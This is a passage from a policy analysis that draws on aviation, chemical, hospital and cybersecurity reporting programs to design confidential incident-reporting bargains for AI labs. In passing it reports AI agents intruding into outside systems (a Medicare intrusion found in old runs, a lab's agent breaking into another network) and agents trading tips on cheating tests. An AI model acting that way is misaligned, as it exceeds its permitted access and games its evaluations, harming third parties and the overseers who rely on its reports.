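This jump is better evidence for an independent report holder than for immunity, because the 1975 program had offered immunity on much the same terms and the main change was in who held the reports. Eisenbraun, however, treats the jump as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. The endorsements and the removal of airline names came at about the same time, so they may also have contributed. But the organizations had refused to endorse the FAA's own program, so NASA's involvement probably helped to persuade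 them.

Besides fear of punishment, another reason to keep reports away from a regulator is that they can reflect on the regulator's own performance. After the government fired most of its air traffic controllers during a 1981 strike, the FAA pointed to falling reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a study for Congress, a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA later raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Its errors had made its own performance look better. An AI report holder inside the US government's testing center could face a similar conflict because the White House has influence over the center.

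### From report to warning

NASA now handles a report in these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a form. A strip at the top gives the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The FAA gets both kinds, with the names still attached.
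3. If a report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever is responsible, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter to ask for more detail.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify people and destroys the original.
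6. The anonymous version goes into a public database.

After the fifth step, NASA has no names left to reveal. According to the FAA's current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

In one early case, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night reported that controllers had assigned an altitude of 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot. It told the FAA, which nobody had done with the United crew's warning, and the FAA changed its procedures there.

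NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*, and an average of about 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). Alerts have not kept pace with reports. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the system produced 130 alerts from 1,464 reports in its first quarter, or one for every 11 reports. From 1976 to 2023, it produced one for every 278. Part of the difference may come from several people reporting the same event. The staff is also small. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that NASA fully processed only about a fifth of reports, and the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997.

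### What the protection covers

The FAA promises not to use a NASA report, or anything derived from one, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. This is use protection, so the agency can still act on a violation that it learns about from radar or another witness. Even then, it will not fine the person or suspend their license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
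- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still formally find that the person broke the rules. After that finding, the person can't get another waiver for five years, so a careless pilot can't keep using reports to avoid penalties.

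The original waiver was more generous. One report protected everyone involved, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that somebody had filed. In 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed abolishing the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders of the waiver replied that only about 3 percent of reports concerned matters the FAA might have punished. A member of Congress also found that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases because it was slow to check with NASA.

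The two sides settled on roughly the present terms, and reporting did not collapse. NASA had received 16,000 reports in the three years before Bond's proposal. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, counted more than 25,000 after a little over four years. These totals may hide a drop in the number of events reported, because each person involved in an event now had to file separately to get protection. Still, aviation workers kept reporting to NASA, which they trusted, after their protection became weaker. This is mild evidence that a disclosure bargain can work without full immunity.

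The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties and gives no protection from private lawsuits.

### Denmark's 2001 law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. The rules on punishment had not changed, but a published report could embarrass its author or attract a prosecutor's attention. In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, Dekker and Laursen (2007) write that reporting can stop completely when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who file reports.

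Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001, and pilots, air traffic controllers and some other aviation workers now have to report safety incidents. Those who do so within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists exceptions for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Failing to report can bring a fine, and so can revealing a reporter's identity. The public can't demand the reports, but the regulator publishes an anonymized summary every year.

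Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the increase in flight operations reports at more than 75 percent. Airlines and pilots had already been filing those reports under an older system, so the much larger increase in air traffic control reports partly reflects how few reports controllers had filed before.

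Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures support combining them but can't show how much either would have achieved alone. The Danish law also takes advantage of pilots and controllers witnessing each other's mistakes. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller is protected only by reporting it too, but an AI lab usually has no such witness.

### When airlines report on themselves

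Pilots and controllers report as individuals, but a disclosure bargain for AI would mostly be with companies. Airlines have made similar bargains with the FAA.

Many airlines analyze data from their aircraft's flight recorders to spot risky habits, such as approaching a runway too fast. In 2001 the FAA adopted a rule against using data from approved programs to punish airlines or pilots, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate acts. A 1996 law also requires the agency to keep safety information secret if a company provides it voluntarily. The European guidance *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* argues that the public loses nothing from this secrecy because the FAA would not otherwise have the information, but this is true only if the company would have withheld it without the protection.

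Flight recorders capture data from every flight, including those where the crew noticed nothing wrong. The nearest AI equivalent is a lab's logs of what its agents did. A similar bargain could protect a lab that regularly searched all its logs and shared the patterns it found. This would reward the kind of review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion.

In another arrangement, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a committee that includes the airline, the FAA and often a union. The committee decides what to do, such as retraining a pilot, and employees whose reports it accepts generally avoid FAA penalties. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, recorded by one industry group. Because the FAA sits on the committee, it can press for a repair immediately, which NASA can't do. But the program requires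 employees to trust the FAA more than they did in 1975.

The aviation program closest to the bargains proposed for labs is one in which companies report their own violations. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006) covers maintenance, flight operations, drug and alcohol testing, and manufacturing. A company can avoid a fine if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting fix. Reports go directly to the FAA, which can refuse the bargain. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns companies that the FAA can shut them down if it doubts they are qualified to operate.

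A case at Southwest Airlines exposed the program's main weakness, which was that an airline could report a violation and continue it if the regulator allowed it. In March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had been flying 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It told the FAA and said it had stopped, but the aircraft made over 1,400 more passenger flights before Southwest finished inspecting them. An FAA supervisor knew and let them fly. Several of the aircraft had cracks.

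The public learned of the case in 2008, after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA office had grown too close to the airline and recommended that the agency confirm repairs and have a second official review each disclosure before closing a case.

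Southwest disclosed its violation, so anyone counting disclosures would have recorded the case as a success. The FAA then failed by accepting the airline's word that it had met the terms. A regulator that offers labs protection in return for fixing a fault would need to test the fix itself, or have it tested by someone with no stake in keeping the lab's cooperation. The case also shows a limit of confidential reporting, because insiders had to go outside the agency to expose the problem.

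### Reports and accidents

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better training and new warning devices over the same period, so it is hard to say how many accidents reporting has prevented. In 1979, NASA's own advisory group called the system an important source of safety benefits but conceded that it had not yet caused significant changes in how aviation organizations worked. Bond said that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought they had learned nothing significant from it. The directors had some motive to say so, because NASA's reports had cast doubt on the FAA's figures for near collisions.

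The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Pilots' reports of near collisions rose every year from 1982, yet Moore notes that 1985 had the second-lowest number of actual midair collisions in 20 years. The FAA found no statistical correlation between reported near collisions and actual ones. The total number of reports to NASA fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

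Changing how people report incidents can also sharply increase the number reported. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* describes a rise from 1,895 reports to 4,394 in a year after the FAA let staff report without fear of punishment and introduced automated reporting at some facilities. The agency said flying had not become riskier and noted that high-risk incidents made up a smaller share of the total. Government auditors doubted that better reporting explained the whole increase. A state that received twice as many AI incident reports after offering protection would face the same dispute over how much of the increase came from better reporting.

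In 2002, after reports showed that small private aircraft in Denmark often strayed onto runways, the regulator ran a campaign to stop it. Reported cases rose to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year under the new law, so the fall is unlikely to reflect a general loss of interest in reporting. The numbers are small, and most of the cases came from one airport, but the figures link reports to a particular hazard and an attempt to fix it.

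### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators identified several causes, including a helicopter route too close to the landing path and controllers who relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026).

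The danger had been visible for years. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane came close to each other near the airport. On 85 of those occasions, or about two a month, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The NTSB got the 15,214 figure by analyzing data after the crash, not by counting written warnings that officials had read and ignored. But local controllers had warned the FAA about the conflict between routes, and NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticizes the agency for not acting on their recommendations. The FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had. Gizmodo reported that the agency had reviewed near collisions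 one at a time, which made it easy to miss that so many had the same cause.

This is the strongest evidence in aviation that collecting information is not enough. The FAA already had the data on this hazard, so pilots and controllers did not need more protection to reveal it. The agency needed someone whose job was to look for patterns and who had the power to move the route.

An independent report holder does not solve that problem and can make it worse. NASA can warn the FAA or an airport about a hazard but cannot order a repair. In the reporting program's first quarter, NASA got responses to 108 of its 130 alerts, though a response did not necessarily mean the hazard was fixed. For AI, a law could let the report holder keep names secret but require the regulator to answer each serious warning by a deadline. The answers would be made public once any security flaw was fixed.

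Investigating a few near misses thoroughly may also reduce risks faster than waiting for patterns to emerge. The Flight Safety Foundation noted early signs that NTSB investigations of individual near collisions quickly reduced local risks, whereas large-scale data analysis could take years to improve the whole system.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best evidence from aviation is about individuals. A pilot can decide alone whether to report and has a license to protect. At a lab, lawyers and executives would probably decide, and they would also consider competitors, customers and investors. A NASA-style system could instead take reports from a lab's staff without the company's permission. But an engineer at a lab usually has no license to lose and has more to fear from the employer than from a regulator, so the system would need strong protection against dismissal, which the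 FAA's waiver doesn't provide.

Reports from AI labs would also be harder to anonymize. NASA can remove an airline's name and leave a useful account of a confusing runway sign. At a lab, only a few employees may know about a particular failure, so any useful description could identify them.

Aviation workers who stay silent also run a higher risk of getting caught. Radar tracks their aircraft, and colleagues hear their radio calls. Bond said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten incidents involving human error. The economic models suggest that an offer of leniency is worth more to people who expect to get caught.

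Airlines have more reason to help each other, too. They fly similar aircraft into the same airports, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. An airline gains no competitive advantage from being the only one to know about a hazard such as a mountain near Las Vegas. Labs also share some hazards, such as the faulty test that sent several labs' models into real companies' systems, and a lab loses little advantage by warning others about them. But aviation offers little guidance on how to get labs to share warnings that would help their rivals compete.

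When an aircraft crashes, the NTSB investigates even if the airline or the FAA doesn't want it to, and it can compare what they said beforehand with what happened. That is how the public learned what the FAA had failed to do near Washington. AI has no such body. When OpenAI invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack, it chose the dates they would examine. Without independent investigations, a lab could understate an incident in its report, receive protection and face little risk of being contradicted.

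Aviation analysts also know roughly what to look for. NASA's staff can sort events such as flying at the wrong altitude or crossing a runway without permission into established categories. A category for AI agents that use an old wiki to trade tips on cheating would not have existed before 2026, so an AI report holder would have to rely more on written accounts and follow-up questions. NASA's analysts sought more detail on about 16 percent of reports in the early years, then aimed to remove the reporter's identity within 72 hours. With AI, analysts might not think of the right question until a similar failure appeared at another lab months later, when they would no longer know whom to ask.

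## Protected reporting in chemicals, hospitals and cybersecurity

Most of the aviation evidence concerns people who report their own mistakes. In three other US programs, the reporters were organizations, which makes these programs a closer comparison for AI labs. The programs differ in what they protect and who can read the reports.

| Program | What organizations hand over | What they get in return | Who can read it |
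|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical audit program, 1991–1996 | Old studies suggesting that a chemical is dangerous | Fixed, capped fines | The regulator and, apart from trade secrets, the public |
| Hospital privilege, since 2005 | Reviews of harm to patients | Patients' lawyers can't demand or use the reviews | Outside safety experts |
| Cyber threat sharing, since 2015 | Technical signs of an attack | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing itself | Federal agencies and other companies |

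### A price list for overdue chemical studies

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The evidence does not have to be conclusive, so a study that finds tumors in rats can be enough. Pesticide makers must submit safety data to get a product approved, but for many industrial chemicals the only relevant studies were in company files.

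Around 1990, the EPA concluded from its enforcement cases that some companies were explaining away worrying results instead of reporting them. Companies complained that the penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The law allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each day a report was late, so a company that reported a study one year late could in theory owe more than $9 million.

The agency responded in February 1991 with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program. The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) required each company that signed up to search its files, submit every study it should have reported, and have a senior official certify the final list. The company would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA gave up all other penalties for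 reporting those studies late. It warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out, and it could still punish a participant for leaving out a study the law covered.

These fees were low. The fee for an animal study was less than a quarter of the maximum fine for one day's delay. A company with many overdue studies paid even less per study, because it reached the cap after 167 animal studies and could submit the rest for free.

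The first version of EPA's agreement treated every submitted study as a violation, but the agency changed this after hearing from the industry. Under the *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), a company neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and if it was caught again, all its submissions together would count as one earlier violation. An admission could have helped people suing over a chemical, which may be why companies resisted it. The program offered no protection from such lawsuits.

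EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* records that 123 companies took part in the program. From 1977 to June 2005, the agency received 16,063 initial reports under section 8(e), about 10,500 of them through the program. The other reports averaged fewer than 200 a year, a rate at which it would have taken about half a century to match the program's total.

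Companies already had a legal duty to report these studies, and most had presumably been ignoring it for years. The program shows that a bargain can bring out findings that a mandate has missed. The low penalties don't fully explain the result, though, because the agency also threatened enforcement at the same time and published a guide to what companies had to report.

The total is a weaker measure of how serious the findings were, because a company risked a heavy fine for leaving a study out but paid little or nothing extra for including a doubtful one. The EPA said it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as their best course. An AI lab facing similar terms might send a regulator thousands of trivial test failures.

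Unlike the aviation programs, the EPA's program led to publication. Companies could keep trade secrets confidential, including the chemical's name, but they had to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a public copy with the secrets removed. The EPA put reports without confidential material in a public docket and an online database. A study with the chemical's name removed could still help a toxicologist, but it was of little use to people living near the factory.

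EPA staff screened each report to decide which chemicals needed a closer look, and passed findings to other agencies. Many companies told the agency that they had warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of what they had reported. The EPA described these results while seeking permission to keep collecting the reports, and did not count how many of the 10,500 studies led to a change.

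The offer covered only old studies and closed after a fixed period, so it gave companies little reason to be less careful in future. A company might have delayed new reports in the hope of a second amnesty, especially after the EPA adopted a general policy in 1995 of reducing penalties for firms that audit themselves. But delaying would have been risky, because the agency had promised nothing more on section 8(e).

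### What DuPont kept back

DuPont took part in the program and settled with the EPA in October 1996. Since 1951 its Teflon plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had used PFOA, a chemical that stays in human blood for years. In 1981 the company tested the blood of eight pregnant employees. According to a petition from the advocacy group EWG, it found PFOA in the umbilical cord blood of one baby and in the blood of another. This was the first direct evidence that the chemical crosses the placenta in humans. By 1987 DuPont also knew that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own community guideline allowed.

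DuPont did not send the EPA either finding. Submitting the 1981 study through the audit program would have cost the company at most $15,000. In 1997 the agency asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont left the study out of its answer. The EPA received both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, according to an agency memo on the case (EPA, 2013).

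DuPont argued that the 1981 results only confirmed what it had already reported from animals and did not establish a substantial risk. Whatever its real reason for not reporting them, it is very unlikely to have been the fine. Disclosure might have led to restrictions on a valuable product and to lawsuits from workers and neighbors, and the program offered no protection from either. Relief from fines mainly brings out findings for which the fine is the worst consequence of disclosure. An AI lab offered the same terms might disclose all its minor failures and still withhold one that threatened its main model.

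If the law had made DuPont's internal studies privileged whether or not the company reported them, Bilott could not have obtained them. A bargain for AI should therefore protect only the findings that a lab reports, so that plaintiffs can still seek the rest.

The EPA began its action against DuPont in July 2004. The fine for withholding the 1981 study for almost 20 years could have reached $183.8 million. The agency settled all eight of its claims for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects. This was still by far the EPA's largest civil administrative penalty to that date.

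One reason for the discount was the audit program. While running it, the EPA suspended its guidance on when companies must report contamination of water and soil, and it did not finish replacing that guidance until 2003. Loose drafting gave DuPont a defense for never disclosing its finding. The company claimed that the EPA had waived its right to punish anyone for failing to report contamination. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the program's documents, and the agency feared that it would recover nothing for the tap water.

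The EPA received more studies after it began administrative proceedings against DuPont for failing to report studies. In December 2004 and January 2005, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents, which included three more studies that it should have reported. Starting in July 2006, it submitted another 176 studies, and the agency decided that 57 of them met its criteria for reporting, according to AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of an EPA case summary. The EPA also noticed a significant increase in reports from the rest of the industry after it filed its first complaint. The agency had an interest in presenting the case as a deterrent, but the pattern is consistent with the economic models, in which leniency works only on firms that expect to get caught.

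A similar program for AI could ask labs to search the logs of their past training and test runs, pay a small fixed fee for each unreported intrusion and publish the results. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old runs, which suggests that such searches can find serious incidents. But the EPA could offer reduced fines because companies were already required to submit the studies and faced large fines if they didn't. No US law clearly required labs to report most of the incidents of 2026, so a regulator would currently have few penalties to reduce.

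### Privileged reviews in hospitals

Courts mostly declined to protect hospitals' candid reviews of their own mistakes, so Congress passed a law to protect them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its reports and analyses of what went wrong to a patient safety organization, a body of outside experts listed by the federal government. The material becomes privileged, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. Medical records stay available to patients, and staff can still testify about what they saw.

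The act also solves two problems that would concern an AI lab. The material generally stays privileged when a hospital shares it with the outside experts, and hospitals may not retaliate against employees who report in good faith.

Hospitals can choose whether to work with a patient safety organization. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 59 percent of general hospitals did, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. Their approval is weak evidence of the program's value, since hospitals that saw no value could leave.

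Some hospitals were understandably unsure how far the privilege reached. In 2017, Florida's supreme court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that the privilege did not cover incident records that state law required the hospital to keep. A lab could face the same uncertainty if it had to report an incident to California and wanted to keep its internal review of that incident out of court. A law that combined mandatory reporting with a privilege would need to specify which documents fall under each.

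Hospitals are unusual because outsiders have measured how much harm their reporting systems miss. Federal inspectors sampled 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2018 and identified 299 harmful events. They then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals gave answers covering 266 of the events. The hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of those events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent.

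That left 94 events that hospitals had definitely captured. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. So regulators learned of 5 of the 266 events through mandatory reporting, partly because the rules covered so few events and partly because hospitals broke them.

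In 2012 the inspectors had found that hospitals missed 86 percent of harmful events, as TechTarget notes. That review covered patients treated in 2008, just before the rules for the new privilege took full effect, so the timing is consistent with the privilege having helped. However, hospitals also adopted electronic records during those years, and the newer review counted events as caught if they were recorded in any monitoring system, not only in incident reports. Neither review compared hospitals that used a patient safety organization with those that didn't.

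Staff also failed to report events for reasons other than legal fear. The 2012 review found that they often didn't realize that they should report an event. A privilege can't help with that, just as a liability shield couldn't have helped the OpenAI staff who missed the warning signs in June 2026.

Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. The inspectors had found similar results more than a decade earlier.

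The act was not meant to inform the public. People who reveal identifiable material from a privileged review can face fines, and patients choosing a hospital can't read what the hospital told its patient safety organization. The privilege probably only slightly weakens hospitals' incentive to be careful, because an injured patient still has the medical record and can hire an expert to interpret it. This is a reason to require AI labs to preserve raw logs and give plaintiffs access to them before the labs' analysis receives any privilege.

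An auditor could also use logs to copy the inspectors' method: draw a random sample of a lab's agent runs, look for intrusions or deception, and check how many the lab had recorded and reported. This would give an estimate of how many incidents go unrecorded or unreported.

### Laws that protect apologies

Doctors who tell a patient about a mistake risk giving the patient evidence for a lawsuit. By the late 2010s, 39 states had passed apology laws, a form of use protection that stops patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

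In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi used eight years of malpractice claims from a national insurer that covered about 90 percent of US doctors in one specialty to test the effects of apology laws. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Among surgeons, they had no substantial effect on either.

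The researchers' explanation is that a patient who blamed the illness for a bad outcome may learn from an apology that a doctor was at fault, and a lawyer can then look for other evidence. Surgical patients are more likely to have realized already that something went wrong.

The result may have other explanations. Many apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor's admission of fault could still be used as evidence. The study also measured the effect of the laws, not of individual apologies, and the result might have been different in another specialty.

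Hospitals that disclose errors and offer compensation for them have had more encouraging results. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims at the University of Michigan's health system fell by about a third after it adopted this approach. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the program may explain only part of the drop.

The apology study casts doubt on use protection as an incentive for AI labs. Most people harmed by an AI system resemble the patients who never suspected an error, because they often can't tell that AI was involved. A lab's lawyers would know that publishing an incident under use protection could lead to lawsuits the lab would otherwise have avoided. This would be better for the public, since injured people would learn that they had a claim. But a legislature that wants labs to volunteer their findings would have to offer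 more than use protection, or make staying silent riskier.

### Sharing the signs of a cyberattack

A company that spots an attack on its network can help others by sharing technical details, such as the internet address the attacker used. Before 2015, some companies worried that sharing these details could break privacy law or, between competitors, lead to antitrust claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share such details with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

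The protection covers the act of sharing but does not excuse the weak security that let an attacker in, so customers whose data was stolen can still sue. This is why the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed still discouraged written reports on breaches while the law was in force. Such a report explains how the victim failed, whereas an indicator describes what the attacker did and can omit the victim's mistakes.

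Indicators suit confidential sharing because other companies can block a hostile address without knowing who was attacked or why the attack succeeded, and publishing the address could alert the attackers. The public and the hacked company's customers learn nothing from the exchange.

The main federal channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs. The number of participants from outside the federal government rose by 13 percent in 2019 and 2020, though DHS OIG (2022), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found limited progress in the quality of what they shared. The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

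Companies had the same legal protection throughout. The inspector general attributed the fall in indicators largely to one unnamed federal agency, which stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving data into the system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. Protection from antitrust suits is not why a federal agency shares indicators, so most of the 93 percent fall is not evidence of how companies respond to protection. A count of reports can also mislead when one large contributor supplies most of them, and the same problem would arise in any AI program with a handful of labs.

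CISA's figures do not include the indicators that companies share privately. In a broader review, the inspectors general of several departments judged sharing under the law adequate but found that barriers remained, according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*. Companies still have reason to be careful, because the law gives them no protection for the breach itself.

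### The lapse of the 2015 law

The law expired at the end of September 2025. Since then, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, in government funding bills, and has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If companies shared because of the legal protection, sharing should have dropped when the law expired.

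A long renewal has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add an unrelated provision that would restrict government pressure on social media companies. A bill in September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, 35 industry groups urged Congress to extend the protections and warned that sharing could suffer without them. In late November the expiry date had not changed.

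Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the law. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Daniel wants Congress to renew the law, so he had good reason to report a sharp drop in sharing if he had seen one.

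His impression is weak evidence that protection doesn't matter. The alliance's members had already built their systems and agreed on how to share, and they could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. One Senate bill would have applied the protections retroactively to the first lapse. A short gap in a familiar program shows little about what companies would do if the protection ended for good, and even less about whether they would have begun sharing without it. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reported that, before the law first expired, CISA had no final plan for keeping its automated system running afterwards. A drop in the official figures could therefore have come from problems at the agency rather than from companies being afraid to share. Daniel said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts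 to its staff and funding.

Labs may already be able to use this law for some warnings. Daniel said its definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. Antitrust protection could help labs, which compete directly and might otherwise hesitate to coordinate. But the law deals with threats from attackers. If a lab's own agent breaks into somebody else's network, the victim can share the technical traces under the law's protection, but the lab could still face legal action over the break-in.

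Repeated expiry dates would also be a bigger problem for a law protecting AI incident reports than they have been for the sharing of cyber indicators. A lab that discloses a damaging incident can't take the disclosure back, and may be sued years later. The 2015 law deals with this by continuing to cover whatever companies shared before it expired. A temporary AI law would need the same clause, or labs would have good reason to delay reporting as the expiry date approached.

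## Statistical studies of penalty relief and safe harbors

The record of a single program can't show how many disclosures firms would have made without it. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing firms that used a legal benefit with similar firms that didn't, or the same firms before and after a change in the law. They have mostly studied pollution violations, price-fixing cartels and companies' forecasts to investors. Nobody assigned the protection at random, so differences between the firms or the years could explain some of the results.

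### The terms of the EPA's audit policy

Since December 1995, the EPA has offered lower fines to firms that report their own violations of environmental law. Its fines include one part that recovers what the firm saved by breaking the rule and another, the "gravity" component, that punishes the firm. The EPA waives the gravity component if the firm finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it within 60 days. If the firm finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts that component by 75 percent. Unlike the chemical audit program, this offer has no closing date.

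The firm must come forward before the agency announces an inspection, and it can't use the policy for the same violation again within three years. The reporting deadline was originally 10 days and is now 21. The EPA also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger.

More than 10,000 organizations have reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the policy, according to the National Law Review. The EPA has long cited such totals as evidence of success.

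### Minor violations

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 cases under the EPA's audit policy, covering about 3,400 violations from 1994 to 1999, with roughly 20,000 violations that the agency had pursued in the usual way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the violations that firms disclosed, but only 17 percent of the others. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the agency's ordinary administrative cases and over $500,000 in the cases it took to court.

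One company, GTE, disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at its telephone sites.

The discount may explain why firms disclosed so many violations like these. Suppose a fine is *F*, the gravity component is a share *x* of it, and the firm puts its chance of getting caught at *p*. The firm pays *F*(1 − *x*) if it reports and expects to pay *pF* if it stays silent, so reporting is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1 − *x*. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and gravity made up 98 percent of its fine, so reporting was worthwhile if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 2 percent. If a factory had saved a lot by not treating its waste, those savings might account for half its fine, and it would gain from reporting only if it thought it was more likely than not to be caught.

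Private lawsuits also give firms more reason to disclose minor violations than serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a paperwork violation generally can't support a private suit once a firm has corrected and disclosed it, whereas an illegal discharge into a river might. They also suggest that some firms may have confessed to small violations as a "red herring", to satisfy regulators and distract them from larger ones.

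These figures can mislead in several ways. Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the disclosed violations, although paperwork violations still dominate if each case counts only once. The comparison group contains violations that the EPA chose to pursue, and nobody knows what share of all violations, including those never found, are paperwork. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so some of the worst could not have appeared among the disclosures. The study is good evidence that firms disclosed different kinds of violations from those inspectors found, but weaker evidence that they were hiding worse ones.

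An AI law could counter this tendency to report trivial findings by offering the largest penalty discounts for the most serious ones, but the public might object.

### Inspections and confessions

Firms seem more willing to report their own violations when they feel watched. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to do so under the audit policy if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them, or if the EPA had singled them out for a campaign. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes one such campaign, in which the agency urged small steel mills to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

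There are other possible explanations besides fear. An inspector who finds one violation may prompt managers to look for others, and regulators tend to inspect facilities that already have more violations to report.

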